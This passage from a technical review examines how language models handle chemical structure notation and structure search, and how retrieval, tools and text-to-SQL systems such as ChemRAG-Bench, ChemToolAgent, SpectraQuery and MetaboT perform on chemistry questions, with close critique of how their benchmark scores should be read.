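The paper reports that accuracy drops under every rewriting, but its tables show that random order alone made little difference. Kekulé form lowered accuracy more, especially for locating atoms. Some of that drop is understandable, since a model has to work out which rings are aromatic when lowercase letters no longer mark them. The columns cover different molecules, with standard errors of up to about three points, so small differences between them mean little.

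Changing the ring numbers affected some models far more than others. On counting, GPT-OSS 20B at high effort fell from 36.1% to 19.5%, while Qwen-3 235B fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%.

For the three models in the table, a molecule's complexity affected accuracy even more than the notation did. Bartmann and colleagues sorted molecules by the Bertz index, which rises with size, branching and rings. Accuracy fell from 55.2% on the simplest group to 34.9% on the most complex for GPT-OSS 120B, and from 50.9% to 20.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

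An older result suggests how a model can do well without working out a molecule's structure. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for the shortest path between two marked atoms. The canonical strings always began at one of these atoms, so a model could often estimate the distance from the other's position in the string. When the strings started elsewhere, the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini models dropped by about 40%.

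Newer models are better at recognizing equivalent strings. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to States*, asked models whether two SMILES strings represented the same molecule, using 300 pairs, about half of which did. GPT-5.2 was right 90.7% of the time, DeepSeek-V4 73.0% and Qwen3.5 Plus 71.7%. GPT-5.2's intermediate steps passed all the automatic checks in only about 23% of cases, so many of its correct answers came with faulty intermediate steps. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well do better. But RDKit can make this comparison reliably in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

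Models also recall less about a compound from its SMILES string than from its name. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge*, asked seven models what each of 896 approved drugs treats. Qwen2-72B was right for 43.5% of the drugs when given the common name and 0.9% when given the SMILES. ChemDFM-v2.0, a chemistry model, could write the correct name for 62 of the SMILES strings, but it gave the right use for only 3.2% of those drugs from the SMILES, compared with 40.3% from the name, so failure to recognize the molecule doesn't fully explain the gap. Supplying the name alongside the SMILES recovered at least 92% of the lost accuracy in the models tested. A search tool should therefore return a compound's name along with its structure.

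### Copying errors and index errors

A structure search can fail because the model miscopies the string, because the index treats equivalent strings as different molecules, or because the index treats different molecules as nearly the same.

The best evidence on copying comes from a related task, reading chemical reactions from published figures. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which software recognizes the molecules and the language model refers to them by number, so the model seldom retypes a structure. In tests with three models, 91 to 98% of the structures copied from a tool's output were correct, compared with 70 to 82% of those the model wrote itself. The model may have had to write the harder structures, which would explain some of the gap. Two general-purpose coding agents had the same tools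 but assembled the answers themselves, and they had written or edited 71 to 79% of their incorrect structures.

Telling the model to copy carefully is a weaker safeguard. *SMDD-Bench* (2026) prompts a model to copy SMILES verbatim from agents' transcripts, then uses RDKit to remove invalid strings. RDKit will catch a missing parenthesis, but not a string for benzamide in place of one for nicotinamide, since both are valid.

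Automatic repair can make an error harder to notice. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) describes a program that makes invalid SMILES valid by translating them into SELFIES, a notation in which every string stands for a valid molecule, and back. But the result may not be the molecule the user meant. For example, if a model left out aspirin's acid group and added a stray parenthesis, the repair could produce `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1`, which is phenyl acetate, a different compound with its own database record.

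If the index treats two SMILES strings for the same molecule as different, a search using one misses a record stored under the other. A text search then returns nothing, while an embedding search returns a neighboring record. Text+Chem T5's searches returned a neighbor more than a third of the time after canonicalization.

The opposite error can occur even with a good similarity measure, as with L-DOPA and D-DOPA. It is more likely when the right record is missing. *Classical structural priors improve neural molecular representations in molecule language models* (2026) reports a test that removed the correct molecule from a collection and then searched for it by its text description. The top three results had an average Tanimoto similarity to the missing molecule of 0.235, or 0.311 with the study's improved method, far below PubChem's default cut-off of 0.9. A model that receives such results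 without the scores has no measure of how poor the matches are.

InChIKeys can distinguish these errors if the program saves the string the model received, the string the model submitted and the record the search returned. If the two strings have different keys, the model changed the molecule. If the keys match but the search misses a record with that key, the fault is in the index. If the search returns a record with another key, the answer should say that it is a different entry.

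### Searching by structure

Chemistry software can solve this problem. It parses the SMILES and rejects it if it is invalid. It then numbers the atoms, ranks them by properties such as element and connections, and writes the canonical string in that order (*GTR-CoT*, 2025). An exact search can then find the record no matter how the model wrote the molecule.

The query and the database must go through the same software with the same settings, because canonical strings differ between programs. Researchers often leave these details out. Kikuchi and colleagues reviewed 174 published studies and, for 71 of them, could not tell from the article or its supplement how the researchers had prepared their SMILES. Searching by InChIKey largely avoids the problem.

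If the full key has no match, the program can search for the key's first 14 characters, which don't encode stereochemistry. It should try a similarity search only if that also fails, and the answer should make this clear, for example with "No record for this compound. The closest is a different compound, with a Tanimoto similarity of 0.88." The model can then refer to the result by its record number, much as in Chen and colleagues' system, and leave the software to fetch the structure.

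CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that indexes chemical literature, has moved in this direction with chemical names. At the CAS Tech Day in July 2026, Polshakov (2026), a data science manager at CAS, described replacing a pure embedding search with a hybrid of exact matching on parts of names, embedding search, and a language model that reasons about the candidates. According to the abstract, embeddings failed on subtle chemical differences in names from patents, which fits the results for SMILES. However, Polshakov is describing his own organization's system, and the abstract gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how much the change helped.

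### What an exact match leaves open

Exact matching finds only the structure in the query, and with salts it is often unclear whether the chemist wants exactly that structure. Acetic acid is `CC(=O)O` and sodium acetate is `CC(=O)[O-].[Na+]`, and even the first 14 characters of their InChIKeys differ. Software can remove the sodium and find the parent acid, but the acid and the salt have different properties. Acetic acid melts at about 17 °C and sodium acetate at about 324 °C. In Chen and colleagues' system, a wrong or missing counter-ion was the only fault in 11% of the remaining errors.

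Tautomers are forms of a molecule that convert into each other when a hydrogen atom moves. A bottle of acetylacetone contains both `CC(=O)CC(C)=O` and `CC(=O)C=C(C)O`. These have different canonical SMILES and different standard InChIKeys, so a search for one form can miss data filed under the other. The standard InChIKey merges some other kinds of tautomer. Software can apply broader rules, but these may merge forms that a chemist wants to keep apart, for instance when studying how they interconvert.

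A query that leaves out stereochemistry is ambiguous. `CC(N)C(=O)O` could be L-alanine, D-alanine or a mixture. All of these share the first 14 characters of the InChIKey, QNAYBMKLOCPYGJ, but a search can't determine which one was in the sample. If the records for the two forms disagree, the program should return both records or ask the chemist. Stereochemistry alone accounted for another 17% of the remaining errors in Chen and colleagues' system.

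The hardest case is a valid string for the wrong molecule. If a chemist asks about L-alanine and the model submits the string from Raja and colleagues' table, the software will parse it, compute the correct key for it and return D-alanine as an exact match. The error occurs earlier, when the name is converted to a structure.

Language models often miss such a mismatch. When Saadi and Wang paired a drug's SMILES with the name of a structurally similar drug, the models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1% of the wrong names. In a related test with mismatched pairs, the models mostly took the drug's identity and medical use from the name, but answered a question about benzene rings from the SMILES. A model can therefore produce a fluent description that mixes two drugs. A safer check is to look up the name in a database, compute the InChIKey of the structure listed there, and compare it with the InChIKey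 of the model's string before running the search.

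## ChemRAG-Bench: how much retrieved text helps with chemistry questions

A model can retrieve the right record and still answer no better than it would have without it. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry*, measured how much retrieval helps by having eight language models answer the 1,932 chemistry questions in ChemRAG-Bench with and without retrieved text. Retrieval raised the average score from 29.8% to 35.1%, with an average relative gain of 17.4%. Most of the gain came from one set of questions, and the results don't show how many of the extra correct answers came from the retrieved text.

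### From question to prompt

The questions come from four existing sets:

| Set | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Chem | 303 | general chemistry, multiple choice |
| SciBench-Chem | 229 | calculations from college textbooks |
| ChemBench4K | 800 | reactions, yields, names and descriptions, multiple choice |
| Mol-Instructions | 600 | open-ended tasks, such as designing a molecule or predicting a reaction |

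The retrieved text comes from six sources with about 101 million snippets in total. Semantic Scholar (research papers), Wikipedia and PubMed (biomedical abstracts) supply most of them. PubChem supplies 14.6 million, US patents 143,000 and OpenStax textbooks 5,521. A PubChem snippet contains a compound's names, SMILES, formula and weight, so it can help turn a name into a structure but can't supply a melting point.

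The query is the text of the question, without the answer options if it is multiple-choice, since a chemist with a real question wouldn't have any. Of the five retrieval algorithms, BM25 ranks snippets by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Contriever, SPECTER and e5 compare embeddings of the query and the snippets. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) merges the other four rankings. In its usual form, it adds 1 / (60 + rank) to a snippet's score for each ranking the snippet appears in, then sorts snippets by total score. A snippet that is second in two rankings scores 2/62, or 0.032, while one that is first in a single ranking and absent from the others scores 1/61, or 0.016.

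In the main experiment, the prompt contains RRF's top five snippets above the question. It instructs the model to answer "based on the given document" and to output only the answer. Without retrieval, the prompt instructs the model to answer directly. Neither prompt gives the model the option to abstain or instructs it to identify the snippet its answer came from.

### Where the gain came from

The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost with retrieval, calculated from the scores that Zhong and colleagues report.

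| Model | MMLU | SciBench | ChemBench4K | Mol-Instructions | Average score, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.3 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +17.1 | 24.4 → 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.3 | +7.6 | +2.0 | +21.3 | 30.2 → 37.7 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.6 | −2.1 | −1.5 | +30.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| ChemLLM 7B | +5.6 | −6.7 | −6.8 | −3.2 | 21.9 → 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama 8B | +2.0 | +0.8 | −6.3 | +4.1 | 24.4 → 24.6 |
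| GPT-3.5 | +3.6 | −0.9 | +14.0 | +16.8 | 29.6 → 38.0 |
| GPT-4o | −0.7 | +3.6 | +7.8 | +24.4 | 42.0 → 50.7 |
| o1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +16.8 | +13.5 | 50.0 → 58.1 |
| Mean | +1.9 | +0.7 | +3.1 | +15.5 | 29.8 → 35.1 |

Mol-Instructions accounts for nearly three-quarters of the average gain. Its score combines several measures, including exact matches, valid SMILES and fingerprint similarity to the right answer, so it can rise a lot without many more correct answers. With retrieval, GPT-4o's exact matches rose from 1 to 14 out of 100 when it designed molecules from descriptions, and from 2 to 26 when it predicted reaction products, but most of its molecules were still wrong.

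Mistral's 30-point gain is even harder to interpret. In reaction prediction, it wrote no valid SMILES strings without retrieval and 29 out of 100 with it, only three of them exactly right. Its average similarity on one fingerprint rose from 0 to 77%. That average must leave out the invalid strings, because it could not exceed 29% if they counted as zero.

Some of the gain from retrieval on ChemBench4K may come from formatting. o1 picked the right starting materials for a given product 5% of the time without retrieval and 50% with it. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0% without retrieval. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so these models were probably writing answers that the scoring program could not read. Zhong and colleagues report this problem only for DeepSeek-R1-Llama, which often ignored the requested format.

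On MMLU, retrieval made almost no difference to the strongest models, and GPT-4o got two fewer of the 303 questions right. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned the material in training. ChemLLM, a chemistry model, did worse overall with retrieval, and its accuracy at predicting molecular properties fell from 60% to 15%. GPT-3.5 fell from 18% to 1% on the same task. On ChemBench4K's questions about reaction products, GPT-4o fell from 93% to 83%. Most models ran only once, so changes of a point or two mean little, but the drops on molecular properties and reaction products are much larger.

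### Which sources helped

Zhong and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 one source at a time. These are its scores, in percent, with RRF:

| Source | MMLU | SciBench | ChemBench4K | Mol-Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 9.7 | 30.5 | 29.0 |
| PubChem | 48.8 | 9.1 | 37.4 | 29.6 |
| PubMed | 48.2 | 9.0 | 37.1 | 25.7 |
| US patents | 49.2 | 10.7 | 43.4 | 56.7 |
| Semantic Scholar | 44.6 | 8.9 | 39.1 | 31.8 |
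| OpenStax | 52.5 | 11.6 | 37.3 | 29.4 |
| Wikipedia | 50.2 | 10.7 | 38.0 | 27.7 |
| All six | 52.8 | 8.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 |

Patents make up about 0.14% of the snippets but nearly doubled the Mol-Instructions score. Adding the other five sources lowered it by 11 points, probably because less useful snippets pushed patents out of the top five. PubChem supplied the largest share of the retrieved snippets for these tasks, but on its own it barely changed the score. Patents can describe how to make a molecule, and some may describe the exact reaction in the question. The model could then look up the answer, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

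On ChemBench4K, every source raised scores by at least 5.5 points with every retrieval algorithm. An introductory textbook helped about as much as PubChem, even though most of the questions are about specific molecules and reactions. This again suggests that part of the gain came from the changed prompt rather than the content of the snippets. Zhong and colleagues don't report a control with random snippets, which would have helped test this.

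When retrieval covered all six sources, GPT-3.5 averaged 38.0% with RRF, 37.7% with Contriever and 32 to 34% with the other three algorithms. The highest average overall, 40.3%, came from using BM25 to search only the patents. So the choice of source mattered at least as much as the choice of search algorithm.

All five algorithms have difficulty when a question gives a molecule as SMILES but the relevant paper uses its name. In *MolE-RAG*, Chan, Kweon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with the same collection of snippets and six models, on tasks such as predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. Without retrieval, the models' average AUROC on that task was 55.8% (50% is chance). Searching with the raw SMILES lowered it to 49.6%, and adding names and task keywords to the query raised it to 57.9%.

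The models did far better, at 73.3%, when they were shown five molecules with similar fingerprints and known answers. Five random molecules with their answers gave only 59.7%, so most of that gain came from choosing similar molecules. For questions about a molecule's properties, a structure search may therefore be more useful than a text search.

### More passages

Zhong and colleagues' introduction describes a log-linear relation between the number of retrieved passages and the score. That would mean

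score = a + b × log(k)

where k is the number of passages and a and b are constants. Under this rule, tripling k always adds the same amount, so going from 5 passages to 15 would help as much as going from 1 to 3.

Retrieving more passages did not consistently improve GPT-3.5's scores when Zhong and colleagues tested it with 1, 5, 10 and 15 passages. Scores rose and then fell on MMLU and ChemBench4K, while on SciBench they fell and then rose. Only scores on Mol-Instructions kept improving, and they gained just 1.29 points between 5 and 15 passages. Extra passages can supply missing information, but they can also distract the model, and the paper recommends five as a reasonable default.

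### What a higher score shows

The benchmark compares two sets of answers, which can show that retrieval changed the score but not that a particular correct answer came from a retrieved passage. The passage might have contained the answer, prompted the model to recall something from training, or merely led it to answer in the right format.

Zhong and colleagues did not separately measure retrieval accuracy or whether the snippets supported the answers. They counted which sources the top 50 snippets came from, but that doesn't show whether the snippets were relevant. The benchmark provides a correct answer for each question but no passage that contains it, so nobody can calculate from its data how often the search succeeded. The models also output only an answer, so a reader can't compare their reasoning with the snippets. As a later section explains, a test of grounding needs separate scores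 for the search and the answer.

### ChemToolAgent

An agent can also use tools that calculate or predict. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 tools, including PubChem search, web search, Python and programs that predict reactions. Both models are now old, but the study is a useful early example of tools helping with some chemistry questions and hurting with others. Scores are in percent, without and then with tools:

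| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Convert SMILES to a systematic name | 0 → 70 | 2 → 70 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 12 → 78 | 22 → 80 |
| Predict starting materials | 0 → 42 | 0 → 42 |
| MMLU chemistry | 80.5 → 71.0 | 76.7 → 70.0 |
| SciBench chemistry | 60.7 → 60.1 | 60.7 → 65.9 |
| GPQA chemistry (graduate level) | 40.5 → 33.8 | 52.3 → 45.9 |

On the specialized tasks, the agents' performance came mostly from the tools. The best reaction-prediction programs scored 78% and 42% without a language model, almost the same as the agents.

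Five of the six scores on the general questions fell. The MMLU drops look larger than they would on the full exam, because Yu and colleagues used only 70 questions and removed those that every model got right in early tests.

GPT-4o scored 60.7% on SciBench in Yu and colleagues' study, compared with 5.0% without retrieval in ChemRAG-Bench. The two studies used almost the same number of questions from the same source, but Yu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, while Zhong and colleagues asked for the answer alone. The prompt probably explains most of the gap. If so, letting the model reason helped far more than retrieval, which added 3.6 points.

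A chemist reviewed the errors GPT-4o made when using tools. On the specialized tasks, over 99% came from the tools, mainly from imperfect prediction programs. On MMLU, over 90% were reasoning errors. In one case, the agent ruled out an option in its analysis but then chose it.

Yu and colleagues suggest two reasons why tools can lower scores. The model has to understand the question, choose tools and interpret their output all at once, which may distract it from the chemistry. Tool output can also be wrong or conflict with what the model learned in training. One test gives the first explanation some support: when prompts included five worked examples before each MMLU question, Claude's score with tools rose from 70.0% to 82.9%, above the 78.6% it got with examples but no tools. GPT-4o improved too, but still did slightly worse with tools than without. The agents had all 29 tools at once,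 so the scores don't isolate the effect of each one. A later experiment on mass spectra adds tools one at a time.

In two of the published errors, a tool made a wrong answer look grounded. In one, the agent searched the web to find which of four elements has the lowest electron affinity. The search tool returned silicon and the agent repeated it, but the correct answer was calcium.

In the other case, the agent had to say whether a drug affects the liver. It put "SMILES:" before the structure, and two tools rejected the input. The agent then called AiExpert, a tool that queries the same language model, and got a general discussion of possible liver damage from similar compounds. The agent answered yes, but the correct answer was no. The log records a tool call before the answer, but the information came from the model's parametric memory.

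### Newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have replicated ChemRAG-Bench or ChemToolAgent with current frontier models. Desai, Sawarkar and colleagues (2026), in *UniK*, reran ChemRAG-Bench with their company's search system, but used the older Llama 3.1 70B. The model scored 58.6% on ChemBench4K, up from 26.3% in the original study. Better retrieval could explain much of the gain, but so could better formatting, since Llama had scored only 2% on choosing starting materials even with the original retrieval. The comparison on Mol-Instructions is less useful because Desai and colleagues label the original study's combined score as exact match.

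Newer models do benefit from tools on specialized work. In *Crucible*, stronger models gained more from tool access than weaker ones. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry, with and without the simulation program PHREEQC, and looked more closely at which answers changed.

| Model | Score without → with simulator | Newly right | Newly wrong | Share of earlier right answers lost | Share of all answers wrong with simulator |
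|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% → 83.5% | 97 | 14 | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% → 84.0% | 104 | 10 | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.0% → 72.5% | 110 | 19 | 35.2% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% → 54.0% | 77 | 24 | 43.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% → 54.0% | 62 | 32 | 41.0% | 46.0% |

Every model got some questions wrong with the simulator that it had got right without it, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that tool use is never purely beneficial. But the last two columns are similar, so models were about as likely to be right with the simulator whether or not they had been right without it. Each question had four options, and many of the right answers without the simulator were probably lucky guesses. The losses are therefore weaker evidence that tools interfere with a model's answers than they appear.

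The simulator more clearly hurt Gemini 3 Flash Preview, whose score fell from a best of 40.5% without it to 23.5% with it. In that test, the program gave the model a table of contents for the simulator's output, and the model often used all 24 steps looking through the sections without answering. When the program put the output directly into the model's input, the score rose to 47.0%.

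## SpectraQuery: a Raman database queried in plain language

A model may already know the answer to a textbook question, but it is unlikely to have memorized a laboratory's own measurements. *SpectraQuery* (Vangara, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about Raman spectra of a working battery. The system takes the numbers from a database and the explanations from a collection of papers. The evaluation scored the database queries and the written answers separately. The answers scored much higher, so some of them must have accurately reported the results of a faulty query.

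An earlier system searched only the literature. In *Enhancing Spectral Knowledge Interrogation*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2024) built a data set called SDAAP from 4,461 papers on spectral analysis, labelling each paper's sample, technique and data-processing methods. When a user asks about predicting the sweetness of apples, for example, a small language model picks out the topic, a word-based search finds papers with matching labels, and a second model writes the answer. The search was 82.8% accurate, and a GPT-4 judge gave the best version's answers an average score of 4.2, compared with 2.8 for ChatGPT 3.5. Chemists can use SDAAP to find out which techniques other people have used, but it contains no spectra, so it can't answer questions about a particular sample.

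### From spectra to a table of peaks

SpectraQuery's data come from an experiment at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory on the cathode (positive electrode) of a lithium-ion battery. As the battery charged and discharged, the instrument scanned a 30 × 30 grid of points at each of 114 timesteps, producing 102,600 spectra in all.

Software removes spikes, smooths each spectrum, subtracts the background and fits the peaks. It then assigns each peak to one of eight families by its position and discards any peak with a confidence below 0.98.

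| Family | Expected position (cm⁻¹) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eg | 476 | metal–oxygen vibrations |
| A1g, discharged | 534.5 | metal–oxygen vibrations |
| A1g, charged | 595.5 | metal–oxygen vibrations |
| D | 1330.5 | disordered carbon |
| G | 1596.8 | graphite-like carbon |
| U1, U2, U3 | 1173.3, 1508.1, 1564.0 | unidentified carbon features |

The database has two tables. One lists the timestep and grid position of each spectrum, and the other lists the family, center, height and width of each peak. If the software finds no peak of a given family in a spectrum, the second table has no row for it.

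A query therefore searches only the fitted peaks, not the spectra. One test question is where the A1g peaks disappear entirely and what kind of failure that indicates. A query can find the points without an A1g row, but it can't distinguish a peak that vanished from one the software fitted with too little confidence.

### Two searches at once

GPT-4, acting as the planner, turns the user's question into an SQL query for the database and a short keyword query for the papers. Its prompt describes the two tables and includes examples of harder patterns, such as ratios and comparisons between timesteps. A program then rejects any SQL that isn't a read-only query on those two tables. This protects the data, but a read-only query for the wrong timesteps will still pass.

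SpectraQuery runs both searches at the same time. The literature search covers 50 papers, split into overlapping passages, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the keyword query. The model then receives these passages and a table of the database results, which the program may shorten. It writes an answer that cites both sources. The user can download a PDF of the queries, the results and the answer.

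Because the searches run in parallel, the planner has to choose the literature keywords before the database returns any results. Vangara and colleagues suggest a second pass, in which an unexpected result, such as a shifted peak, would lead to a more specific literature search.

### The D/G ratio, worked through

The D peak comes from disordered carbon and the G peak from graphite-like carbon, so the height of D divided by the height of G is a rough measure of disorder. One test question is which timestep has the highest D/G ratio and what that implies. The two heights are in different rows of the same table, so the query has to join the table to itself. A suitable query could look like this:

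```sql
SELECT s.ts, AVG(d.height / g.height) AS d_over_g
FROM samples s
JOIN peaks d ON d.sample_id = s.id AND d.family = 'd'
JOIN peaks g ON g.sample_id = s.id AND g.family = 'g'
GROUP BY s.ts
ORDER BY d_over_g DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The two JOIN lines find the D peak and the G peak at each point. The database then divides one height by the other, averages the ratios for each timestep, sorts the timesteps by that average and returns the highest.

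The question doesn't specify how to combine the 900 points, though, and the choice can matter a great deal. Here are four points from an imaginary timestep:

| Point | D height | G height | D/G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 290 | 10 | 29.0 |
| 4 | 200 | no peak found | – |

The query above would return 10.4, the average of the three ratios, the highest of which is 29.0. Dividing the average D height of those three points by their average G height gives 2.4. The query also drops point 4 without warning because that point has no G row to join, even though carbon with no detectable G peak may be the most disordered.

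SpectraQuery's published answer is timestep 5, with a ratio of 29.27. Vangara and colleagues note that a ratio above 1 typically indicates significant disorder, so 29 is very high. It could reflect a real change in the carbon or come from a few points where the G peak is barely detectable. The answer doesn't mention either possibility or explain how the points were combined. It describes the ratio as a sign of significant disorder and cites papers to suggest structural degradation and reduced conductivity. Timestep 5 of 114 is also oddly early for damage from cycling to peak. A chemist would want to look at the spectra before accepting that explanation.

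### What the scores imply

Vangara and colleagues tested SpectraQuery on 30 questions and used GPT-5 as the judge. To grade each SQL query, GPT-5 received the question, the query itself, whether it ran, and the rows it returned. It gave 1 point to a fully correct query, 0.5 to one that was partly correct, and 0 to one that failed or badly misinterpreted the question. It judged the queries three times.

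GPT-5 scored groundedness by comparing each answer with the database results and the retrieved passages. An answer got 1 point if these sources supported every claim, 0.5 if they supported only some, and 0 if they didn't support the main claims.

| Test | Score | Equivalent out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL, first judging run | 80.0% | 24 |
| SQL, second and third runs | 78.3% | 23.5 |
| Groundedness, 5 passages | 83.3% | 25 |
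| Groundedness, 10 passages | 93.3% | 28 |
| Groundedness, 15 passages | 96.7% | 29 |

The paper describes the SQL scores as the share of queries that were fully correct. But 78.3% of 30 is 23.5, which can't be a count of queries. The figure looks more like an average of the rubric scores, with partly correct queries earning half a point. If so, the share of fully correct queries could be well below 80%, because a score of 80% (24 points out of 30) could mean either 24 correct queries and 6 failures, or 18 correct queries and 12 partly correct ones.

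On either reading, at least six queries were not fully correct, because a query can lose at most one point and even the best run lost six. With 15 passages, the answers lost only one point for groundedness, so at most two were not fully supported. Even if both came from faulty queries, at least four other faulty queries led to answers that GPT-5 judged fully supported. If the scores are averages, that minimum rises to five, because the 23.5-point runs lost 6.5 points and so had at least seven faulty queries.

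The totals give only a minimum, which assumes that both tests used the same queries. Vangara and colleagues present the scores for individual questions as heat maps, and comparing the two sets question by question would give the actual number.

Adding more papers can't correct a faulty SQL query, so the rise in groundedness from 83.3% to 96.7% doesn't mean the numbers in the answers became more accurate. Some of the rise may come from the test itself, since a judge with 15 passages has more text in which to find support for a claim than a judge with five.

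### How a flipped inequality produces a supported answer

The SQL errors that Vangara and colleagues describe include missing conditions, incorrect joins and flipped inequalities. Another of their test questions shows what a flipped inequality could do. It requests all timesteps where the average charged A1g peak is lower than the average D peak, and asks what it means when carbon dominates over the metal-oxide lattice. With invented heights, the data might be:

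| Timestep | Average A1g, charged | Average D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 180 |
| 40 | 220 | 210 |
| 80 | 150 | 260 |
| 110 | 120 | 310 |

The correct query uses `<` and returns timesteps 80 and 110. If the planner writes `>` instead, the query still runs normally but returns timesteps 10 and 40, and the model reports that carbon dominates at those timesteps. A judge who compares this answer with the returned rows can reasonably call it supported, even though it is the opposite of the truth.

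The literature search doesn't help catch the mistake either. The planner bases the keywords on the question, so the search returns the same passages about carbon even if the inequality is reversed. The model can then use real papers to explain why carbon dominates at the wrong timesteps.

As with the mistyped melting point in the benzophenone example, the answer is supported but wrong. Here, however, every record in the database is correct, so checking the records would not uncover the error. Nor would the list of timesteps alone, but if the query also returned the two averages, the model or the reader could see that 300 is not lower than 180.

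Not every faulty query has this effect. Some may have failed to run, and an answer that then relied only on the papers could still count as supported. An answer based on a partly correct query may also be mostly right. For instance, if the planner leaves out one of two conditions, the query will return all the right points along with some extra ones.

### Papers, expert ratings and missing baselines

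To test the literature search, experts chose the five most relevant papers for each question. Vangara and colleagues report that the top five results included 60% of the relevant papers on average (recall at five), and that about 58% of the results were relevant. The top five passages came from only 2.3 different papers on average, and the researchers attribute some of the unsupported claims to this lack of variety.

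However, the recall figures don't fit their definition. The paper reports a recall of 0.433 for the top result alone, but one result can include at most one of the five relevant papers, for a recall of 0.20. The figures may instead be the share of questions for which the search found a particular paper, such as the best one. In that case, 0.60 would mean 18 of the 30 questions.

Three battery scientists at SLAC also rated ten answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers averaged 4.57 for relevance, 4.37 for grounding in evidence, 4.33 for clarity, 4.17 for scientific accuracy, 4.13 for both completeness and usefulness, and 4.03 for depth. Ease of tracing the citations scored lowest, at 3.27. The high grounding score is harder to interpret as a result, because a reviewer who struggles to trace a citation can't easily confirm that it supports the claim.

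The ratings may also not reflect many of the SQL errors, because the reviewers saw answers to the first ten questions, which cover core measurements, and most of the SQL failures were on more complex questions. All three reviewers were colleagues of the researchers.

The paper names three baselines: searching only the literature, running only the SQL, and writing a single SQL query directly from the question. It reports no scores for them, and its limitations section calls them "conceptual baselines". The evaluation therefore can't show whether SpectraQuery's planner writes better SQL than GPT-4 would with a simpler prompt.

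The test is also small. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the improvement from 10 passages to 15 amounts to a single point on one rubric. All the questions concern one experiment, and another laboratory's database could have more tables and less tidy data. The three SQL runs show that GPT-5 was fairly consistent, but not that it was right, because it had no expert-written query to compare with. (A later section discusses how far to trust model judges.)

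### MetaboT's lookup of identifiers

*MetaboT*, the metabolomics system that rewrites failed queries, had reference queries for its evaluation. It searches a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) that connects mass spectra from 1,600 plant extracts with chemical structures, species and biological activities.

To query the graph, a model must structure the query correctly and use exact identifiers. For example, a question about compounds in the plant *Tabernaemontana coffeoides* requires the plant's Wikidata identifier, Q15376858, which few models are likely to produce correctly without looking it up. MetaboT divides the work among several agents, each with its own prompt and tools. One agent looks up plants in Wikidata, biological targets in ChEMBL and chemical classes in a reference file, and uses a GNPS service to convert SMILES to InChIKeys. Another then writes the SPARQL query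 using these identifiers.

The developers and domain experts wrote 50 questions and scored 49 of them. The table gives the percentage of correct queries:

| System | All questions | Low complexity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single attempt | 8.2 | 18.2 | 10.5 | 0 |
| MetaboT with GPT-4o mini | 12.2 | 0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| MetaboT with GPT-4o | 83.7 | 81.8 | 89.5 | 78.9 |

The single-attempt GPT-4o was given a description of the graph but could not look up identifiers, so it had to produce them from what it had learned in training. That probably explains much of the gap, although MetaboT also had worked examples and could retry. The agents alone were not enough, since the same system with GPT-4o mini got only six questions right. It often rejected valid questions before any agent wrote a query.

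The comparison may favor MetaboT somewhat, because its developers had it draft the reference queries, which they then corrected by hand. A correct query in a different style might therefore have looked less like the reference, although people reviewed the automatic scores. The developers left out the 50th question because a retry happened to reproduce its reference query, but including it would change the score by less than two points either way.

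MetaboT with GPT-4o took about 80 seconds per question, compared with 10 seconds for the single attempt, and cost about 6 cents per question. The tests date from November 2024, and MetaboT now uses GPT-5.5 by default, so the current version may score higher.

MetaboT's 83.7% and SpectraQuery's roughly 80% are not directly comparable because the databases, questions and scoring all differ. MetaboT's evaluation also assessed only the query, so it can't show how often the system turned a wrong result into a convincing summary, a problem revealed by SpectraQuery's paired scores.

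### Errors without an error message

MetaboT rewrites a query once if it fails or returns nothing. If the second query also returns nothing, the graph may lack the data or both queries may be wrong. A wrong query that returns some rows doesn't trigger a retry. PubChem query URLs have the same weakness.

Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models*, tested 13 models on a database of objects in the night sky. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best, returned exactly the right rows for 97% of simple queries, but only 44% of medium ones and 59% of hard ones. The prompts even supplied background facts the questions required, such as converted dates. The system corrects a query only if running it produces an error, so many wrong results would have reached the user unchanged.

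Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, found similar results with a database of Chicago crimes. When a query failed an initial check, their agent used the error message to rewrite it, and all 160 such queries eventually ran. With detailed prompts, about 5% of the agent's queries still returned wrong results. Rao and colleagues scored the written answers against the rows the agent's own query had returned, so here too, an accurate summary of the wrong rows could get full marks.

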